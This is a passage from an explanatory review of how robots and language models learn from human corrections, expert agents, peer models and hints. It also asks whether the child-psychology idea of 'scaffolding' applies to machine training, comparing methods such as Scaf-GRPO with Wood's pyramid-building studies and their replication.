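| Insertion (*PathTime-VLA*) | 45% | 95% |
| Opening a microwave (*PathTime-VLA*) | 75% | 95% |
| Tape and drawer (*PathTime-VLA*) | 95% | 95% |

In practice, the robot needed human corrections to learn the dashboard task, and even ten times as many demonstrations could not replace them. Corrections did not help it learn the flip, a fast movement that a person can hardly correct halfway through. The robot also needed to practice on its own. When Luo and colleagues trained it only to imitate people, using as many corrections as before, it assembled the dashboard 41% of the time.

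A robot that is already fairly good at a task may not need human corrections to improve. In *π∗0.6*, Physical Intelligence (2025) used only the robots' own attempts, 300 in each of two rounds, to improve a model that folds T-shirts and shorts. Its success rate passed 90% after the first round, and by the end it folded 50% more items an hour. For a harder task, assembling cardboard boxes, each round combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 in which an expert could step in. Physical Intelligence did not train the same task both with and without corrections, so the results don't show how much the experts contributed. The company thinks corrections are good for fixing large mistakes and finding new solutions, but not for subtler qualities such as speed. People still judged the results and reset the scene.

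Physical Intelligence's method labels every human correction as a good action. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that this is often untrue. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot, and a fully trained robot would often have done something better than the person did. People also didn't react to single bad moves. They tended to step in when progress had stalled, which the researchers express as

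V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

where V estimates how promising the robot's situation is and δ is a small threshold. This resembles the way parents decide when to help a child.

Their method therefore treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. The robot gets a small bonus for corrected actions, but a separate value estimate ignores the bonus so that it doesn't raise the estimated value of earlier steps. Otherwise the robot could learn to get stuck because being stuck brings help. Robots trained with the bonus packed a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials, while robots that learned from corrections without it never completed the task.

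The timing of a teacher's intervention also matters. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compared robots whose teachers stepped in after an error with robots whose teachers stepped in just before one. In 120 successful runs each, the first group made 214 unnecessary recovery movements and the second made 21. A robot that mostly sees people recovering from mistakes apparently learns to make recovery movements even when nothing has gone wrong.

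Correcting robots still takes a lot of human work. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a person controlled the robot for 47% of its steps under an existing method and 32% under a new one. The new method also raised the average success rate from 58% to 82.5% and cut training from 81 minutes to 63. These figures suggest very roughly 20 minutes of human control per task with the new method, down from 38.

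Other groups try to reduce the amount of human help each robot needs. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, had two people supervise twelve robots, one correcting them remotely and the other watching for problems and resetting objects. The robots succeeded 80% to 95% of the time on four tasks. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model that detects unproductive attempts and guides the robot back, which reduced human interventions by 57% and slightly improved success. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), a robot could learn as much from its own attempts, filtered by an automatic check, as from the same number of human demonstrations.

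### Learning by watching another agent

These teachers were all trying to help, but an agent can also learn from an expert that is just doing its own task, if the agent has some reason to pay attention. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) placed novices in a grid world with experts. Each agent had to visit several goals in an order it did not know. It earned points for a correct visit and lost points for a wrong one, so exploring risked losing points. Novices got no reward for copying.

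Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly failed to produce social learning, even though following an expert would have revealed the order. The novice sees the expert score, but it receives no reward itself at that moment, so nothing strengthens the habit of watching. The researchers added a second training objective, in which the novice predicts what it will see next:

L = (1/T) Σₜ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|

Here sₜ₊₁ is the next view of the world, ŝₜ₊₁ is the novice's prediction of it, and T is the number of steps. Because the expert moves, a novice can't predict well without representing what the expert does. With this objective, novices learned to follow experts' cues, including in new environments. Novices that alternated between training with experts and training alone also became better on their own than agents that had always trained alone.

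Novices that faced the full penalty from the start needed the partner to learn the task. The researchers could train experts without a partner by starting with a low penalty and raising it gradually.

### Measuring what remains when the expert leaves

Following an expert around is different from learning the route. Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, separated the two with a score for agents in a similar three-dimensional game:

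CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. A_full is the agent's score when the expert stays for the whole episode, A_half is its score when the expert leaves halfway through, and A_solo is its score with no expert. The metric is about 0 for an agent that ignores the expert. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but scores nothing alone matches the expert's score in the first test and gets half of it in the second, which gives ½ + ¼, or 0.75. The metric is close to 1 for an agent that follows the expert perfectly and remembers the whole route.

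The score measures how much an agent uses the expert, not how capable it is. A highly capable agent that needs no help also gets about 0, because its solo score is subtracted. Averaging can also give different agents the same score. An agent that earns three-quarters of the expert's points whether or not the expert leaves gets 0.75 too, although it remembers everything it learned.

The best agents kept following the demonstrated route after the expert had gone. They had a memory and an added training objective that made them predict where the other player was. During training, the expert disappeared and returned at random, because an agent that can always follow an expert has little reason to memorise the route. These agents could copy a human player within a single episode, although they had trained only with artificial experts.

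### Passing skills to the next generation

An agent that copies another perfectly can only match it. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, asked whether agents could build on what earlier agents had found. In one version, each generation started with fresh parameters and could watch a trained member of the previous generation. The chance of seeing that member fell during training, so the new agent could imitate at first but later had to explore. In the other version, the parameters stayed fixed, and agents passed on what they had discovered within an episode.

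On tasks such as finding a hidden sequence of goals, later generations did better than earlier ones and better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. Single-lifetime agents could improve too, but they tended to settle on a worse solution. The balance between watching and exploring mattered, because agents that rely too much on their predecessors discover nothing to pass on.

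Some of the advantage in the first version may come from restarting training from scratch, which can remove behaviours a network picked up early on. A control in which generations restart just as often but have no predecessor to watch would show how much the predecessor adds.

### Language models that train together

A language model can train against a copy of itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on simple games in *SPIRAL*, with only the result of each game as a reward. Training on a small version of poker improved its results in mathematics by 8.6% and in general reasoning by 8.4%, more than imitating 25,000 expert games did.

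It is less clear that the model learned to reason by playing poker. Other Qwen models have improved at mathematics after training with random rewards, so choosing the winner of each game at random would be a useful control.

Models can also learn to cooperate. In *MAPoRL* (2025), Park, Han and colleagues had several models answer a question and discuss their answers, and rewarded them for both the result and the discussion. Training the models together improved their joint answers, including on unfamiliar kinds of question. Training a model alone was not enough to make it a good collaborator, which is unsurprising because the task involves working with other models.

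For ordinary problem-solving, training with partners seems mainly to help models keep improving for longer. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) had copies of one model discuss problems with each other, then trained the copies on different parts of those discussions. The copies stayed more varied and kept improving for more rounds than a single model trained on its own output.

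### Interaction without training

In many systems, several models now exchange messages without any change to their weights. In the best-known arrangement, debate, each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. This can improve accuracy, but so can taking a majority vote without any discussion. If three models are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority answer will be right about 78% of the time.

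Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that voting explained most of the improvement usually credited to debate. They also proved that, in a simplified model, discussion does not change the average agent's expected belief in the right answer, because a persuasive mistake spreads as easily as a correction. The proof wouldn't apply if one agent could check answers or knew something the others didn't, and the teachers in most successful experiments had such an advantage.

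Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents also learned from the expert without changing their weights, by keeping the route in memory for the rest of the episode. But earlier training had taught them to watch a partner and remember what it did, and models in a debate have usually had no similar training.

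## Whether "social scaffolding" in machines is more than a metaphor

Developers often say that a teacher "scaffolds" a student model, a term borrowed from research on children. If the comparison is more than a metaphor, it should help predict which kinds of support work and when a teacher should stop giving them.

The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term "scaffolding" in 1976, after watching a tutor teach children aged three to five to build a pyramid from 21 interlocking blocks. They meant help that lets a novice solve a problem "beyond his unassisted efforts", as Stone (1998) explains in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*. The tutor takes charge of the parts that are too hard, so the child can concentrate on the rest. The aim is for the child to understand the task as well as finish the pyramid, and so to need less help with the next one.

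Wood, Bruner and Ross listed six things a tutor does. Three deal with the problem: simplifying it, pointing out what matters and demonstrating a solution. The other three keep the child working by attracting interest, holding attention on the goal and controlling frustration.

A good tutor also adjusts the amount of help. *The Why?* (Wood, 2021) describes five levels of help, from general encouragement, through specific instructions and pointing, to demonstrating the next step. The tutor gives more help as soon as the child fails and less after the child succeeds. Wood found this rule easy to state but very hard to follow, partly because nobody can say in advance how long to let a particular child struggle.

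*Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, identified three criteria for scaffolding. Help must be contingent, which means that it depends on how the learner is doing, it must fade, and responsibility for the task must pass to the learner. *Scaffolding*, a chapter on debates in the field, treats the need for fading as unsettled. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) insists on fading and calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence", because the person and the support accomplish the task together. By this standard, a calculator is not a scaffold for someone who always uses it for long division.

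### Scaffolding and the zone of proximal development

Vygotsky never used the word "scaffolding", and the 1976 paper did not mention him. Stone credits the education researcher Courtney Cazden with explicitly connecting scaffolding to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development in 1979. Two children who do equally well alone can have different zones, because one may manage harder tasks with help. The zone describes what a learner is ready to do with help, and scaffolding is one way of giving that help. Xi and Lantolf (2020), in *Scaffolding and the zone of proximal development*, argue that any similarity between the two ideas is partial at best.

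One could define a machine's zone as the set of problems x for which

p(x, alone) < a and p(x, with help) ≥ b

where p is the chance of success and a and b are chosen thresholds. Suppose a is 10% and b is 50%. A problem that a model solves 2% of the time alone and 60% of the time with a hint is in its zone. A problem that it solves 2% of the time either way is not. The definition has to limit the help, because a teacher who dictates the answer could bring every problem into the zone.

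### Which training methods meet the criteria

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models a training method on scaffolding. A program gives a language model hints when the model fails and stops once the model succeeds alone. The table compares this method with four others.

| Training | Is the help contingent? | Does it fade? | Does the learner take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings (Ouyang and colleagues) | The score is, but the amount of help is not | No, it stops when training ends | Yes |
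| Corrected passages (BabyLM baseline) | Yes, the teacher revises the student's own text | No | Yes, but with little improvement |
| Social meta-learning (Cook and colleagues) | Yes, the teacher comments only on wrong attempts | Partly, since a student that succeeds sooner gets fewer comments | Only partly, since its advantage appears with a teacher present |
| Corrections of robot arms (Luo and colleagues) | Yes, an operator steps in when the robot goes wrong | Yes | Yes |
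| Hints (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, in timing and amount | Yes | Yes |

Only the robot corrections and the hints clearly meet all three criteria. Raters give a model just as much feedback late in training as early on. Social meta-learning makes a student better at using help, so it is closer to what Pea calls distributed intelligence.

### Hints that a model outgrows

Zhang and colleagues wanted to help models learn from problems they always fail. Their reinforcement learning, like Olmo 3's, compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when every attempt in the group fails.

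For the first 15% of training, the model works without hints to learn what it can on its own. After that, whenever every attempt at a problem fails, the program adds a hint to the prompt. The first hints name a concept or formula, the next outline a plan, and the last give a concrete step of the calculation. The program reveals each kind of hint a little at a time and stops as soon as the model answers correctly. The correct answer then replaces one of the failed attempts in the group, which gives the model something to learn from.

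DeepSeek-R1 generated all the hints in advance from worked solutions. The failures of the model receiving them therefore determine how much help it gets, but not the content of the hints. A tutor who sees a child pick up the wrong block can point out that mistake, whereas this program has the same hints ready whatever mistake the model made.

The method also relies on the skill carrying over to problems without hints, because it trains the model to give the successful answer when the prompt contains both the problem and the hint, rather than the problem alone. When the researchers tried to train the model to give the same answer without the hint, training became unstable. Song and colleagues had more success with a similar idea, and their students learned to give revised answers to the original questions.

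The skill carried over to some extent. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 45.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Four other models gained between 2.7 and 3.9 points. One was a Llama model, which is reassuring because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. But three-quarters of the first model's gain came from the three smallest tests, where it solved only about ten more problems in total.

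The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 50.9 |
| No concept hints | 49.2 |
| No planning hints | 48.6 |
| Only the most concrete hints | 48.4 |
| No concrete hints | 48.0 |
| Each hint shown all at once | 47.7 |
| Hints from the start of training | about 46.2 |
| No hints | 45.2 |

The most concrete hints alone produced 3.2 points of the full method's 5.7-point gain. So more than half of the benefit came from giving the model some way to succeed at hard problems, and the rest came from starting with the vaguest hint. Most of the other differences are too small to rank the versions. On AIME 2025, for example, the versions with some hints removed or shown all at once solved one to three fewer of the 30 problems than the full method, and that alone lowers their average by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

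Giving hints from the start had a much larger effect, eliminating most of the gain. This is the study's best evidence that the timing of help matters and that a model can come to depend on help it gets too early. A yoked control would provide better evidence by giving one copy of the model hints at the moments when another copy had needed them, regardless of the first copy's own progress. If both copies learned equally well, the benefit would come from the content of the hints, and matching them to the model's progress would add nothing.

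Zhang and colleagues also counted "graduations", in which the model went from needing a hint on a problem to solving it alone. A smaller Qwen-Math model had 2,670 graduations in the first 300 steps, while with ordinary training it went from failing a problem to solving it 1,123 times. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the counts were much closer, at 483 and 434. The two counts measure slightly different things, but they show that the model often stopped needing hints.

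Help can also fade without being contingent on the learner's progress. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Zeyu Huang and others that gives a model the opening of a correct solution and shortens it on a schedule during training, whether or not the model is ready for less help.

### A zone that nobody measured

Salhan and colleagues wanted their teacher, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, to use language within a small student model's zone of proximal development. They used the CEFR, a scale of difficulty for people learning foreign languages, rather than estimating the zone by testing what the student could do with and without help. At each turn, the teacher proposed five replies, and a second model estimated their CEFR levels. A program then chose one based on its estimated level and the teacher's own ranking.

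The target level rose in five stages from A2 (elementary) to C2 (near-native), whether or not the student had mastered the previous stage. A separate run reversed the order. If the student learned best from language just above its own level, the order should have mattered, but both students finished with an average of 30.73 on the standard BabyLM tests.

The order also made no consistent difference to the cohesion of the students' replies. On a combined measure, the student that started with easy language finished at 0.47 and the other at 0.40, but one stage earlier they had scored 0.47 and 0.46. A student whose teacher did not control the difficulty reached 0.50, although that teacher was also a different model. Salhan and colleagues suggest that five candidate replies may have been too few, since the original version of the method used 20.

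The experiment tested a curriculum, meaning a planned order of difficulty, and provides little evidence about the zone. Salhan and colleagues also interpret another result as a benefit of strong scaffolding, because the training method that kept the student closer to its teacher's replies worked better. But staying close to those replies is imitation, and the teacher's help did not fade.

### Whether contingent help works for children

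The evidence that contingent help works for children is weaker than the popularity of the idea suggests. In 1978 Wood and two colleagues divided 32 three-year-olds into four groups of eight and taught them to build the pyramid. In one group, the tutor moved one level up or down after each failure or success. The other groups got less responsive help, such as demonstrations only. Children who received this contingent help did much better when they later worked alone, but Stone notes that nobody had tested their ability beforehand.

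*What it takes to tutor* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with 285 three-year-olds. The researchers, led by Nienke Smit of Utrecht University, published their plan in advance. Their tutors followed the rule 69% of the time, compared with 70% for the original tutor. This time, children who had received contingent help did no better than the others when working alone.

The education writer Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, reports that the three comparison groups performed much as they had in 1978. The original finding therefore rested on eight children, who had been unusually active and may have been keener. The replication leaves the question open for other ages and tasks. In a 1993 experiment that Stone describes, 64 third graders learned to solve balance-scale problems faster with help adjusted to their performance, and remembered more afterwards.

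Smit suggested to Hendrick that many three-year-olds cannot yet sustain joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and both know it. If that is why the help failed, the three criteria leave out an ability a child needs before scaffolding can work.

### The functional and relational readings

If scaffolding is defined by its function, any learner who receives help that meets the three criteria is scaffolded, whether the learner and helper are people or machines. Wood's later work fits this definition, since he programmed computers to give children contingent help when they asked for it.

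On a relational reading, scaffolding also needs joint attention, a shared goal or a bond between teacher and learner. Stone counts emotional engagement and shared understanding among its central features. Wood's work also supports this reading, because he thinks tutoring grows out of an inborn tendency to help. He describes toddlers who had learned to get biscuits out of a tube and then, without being asked, helped another toddler who was struggling. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who distinguishes copying what someone does from true imitation, which also takes account of what that person intends. Collins would also require membership of a society.

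The teacher in social meta-learning can be a frozen copy of the student, which supplies little of this. The two have a lot in common because they start with the same parameters. But the copy does not learn about the student from one lesson to the next, and it is unaffected by whether the student learns.

The functional reading predicts that help fitted to the learner will work better than the same help given at other times, and that replacing the helper will make no difference if the help stays the same. Smit's result counts against the first prediction, at least for three-year-olds working with blocks, but the result for early hints supports it in language models. The second also has some support. When Deng and colleagues trained a model to take over part of a robot supervisor's job, people had to intervene much less and the robots succeeded slightly more often.

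The relational reading predicts that the same help will do less good without a relationship. Researchers could use Smit's suggestion to test this by repeating the experiment with older children and recording when the child and the tutor are attending to the same block. If contingent help works only at those times, joint attention matters. If children learn and remember just as much from a program that has no relationship with them, the relational reading is probably wrong.

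The prediction is harder to apply to current language models. In the training methods in the table, a language model receives only text and scores. The same text and scores change the model in the same way whether they come from a devoted teacher or a recording. A relationship with a teacher can therefore affect the model only by changing which text and scores it receives. With a child, the relationship can also affect how long she pays attention and whether she cares about the pyramid.

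Bhoopchand and colleagues' simulated agents come closer to attending to a teacher, because they learned to predict where an expert was. Hillier and colleagues link this focus on the expert to joint attention. However, the attention went only one way, because the expert was following its own route. This suggests that a learner may need to keep track of its teacher, but not that the teacher must attend to the learner.

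A defender of the relational reading could reply that these agents were not scaffolded because there was no relationship. This reply makes a relationship part of the definition of scaffolding, so no experiment with machines could count against the relational reading. To make a claim about learning, the defender has to name something that a learner cannot acquire without a relationship.

### When another word would do

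The term "scaffolding" has explanatory value when the same help would have worked less well at another time or in another amount. Hints are an example, since giving them too early led to worse results. The robots are a weaker example. The dashboard robot needed corrections that ten times as many demonstrations could not replace, but nobody tested the same corrections at the wrong moments. "Curriculum" is just as informative a term for a fixed sequence of difficulty levels or a solution that gets shorter on a schedule. The BabyLM teacher's corrected passages are well described as training data until someone shows that it matters whose writing the teacher corrected.

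Stone warns that a metaphor is too strong when it leads people to assume properties that aren't there. "Scaffolding" carries this risk because half of the original tutor's work was keeping a child interested, focused and calm. A language model does not leave the task during training, and its trainers can sample eight failed attempts without frustrating it. They can also measure exactly how often it succeeds, which makes Wood's hardest problem, deciding when to step in, much easier.

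The word "social" adds even less when applied to the hints, which a model wrote before training began and a program looks up. The hints meet all three criteria for scaffolding, but only on the functional reading, because no one is present.

The comparison with children also points to a limitation. Stone cites Yrjö Engeström's complaint that scaffolding is "restricted to the acquisition of the given", because the tutor already knows how the pyramid should look. Zhang and colleagues' method has the same restriction, because writing the hints for a problem requires a worked solution to it. A model might later apply what it learned to unsolved problems, but it would do so without this kind of help.
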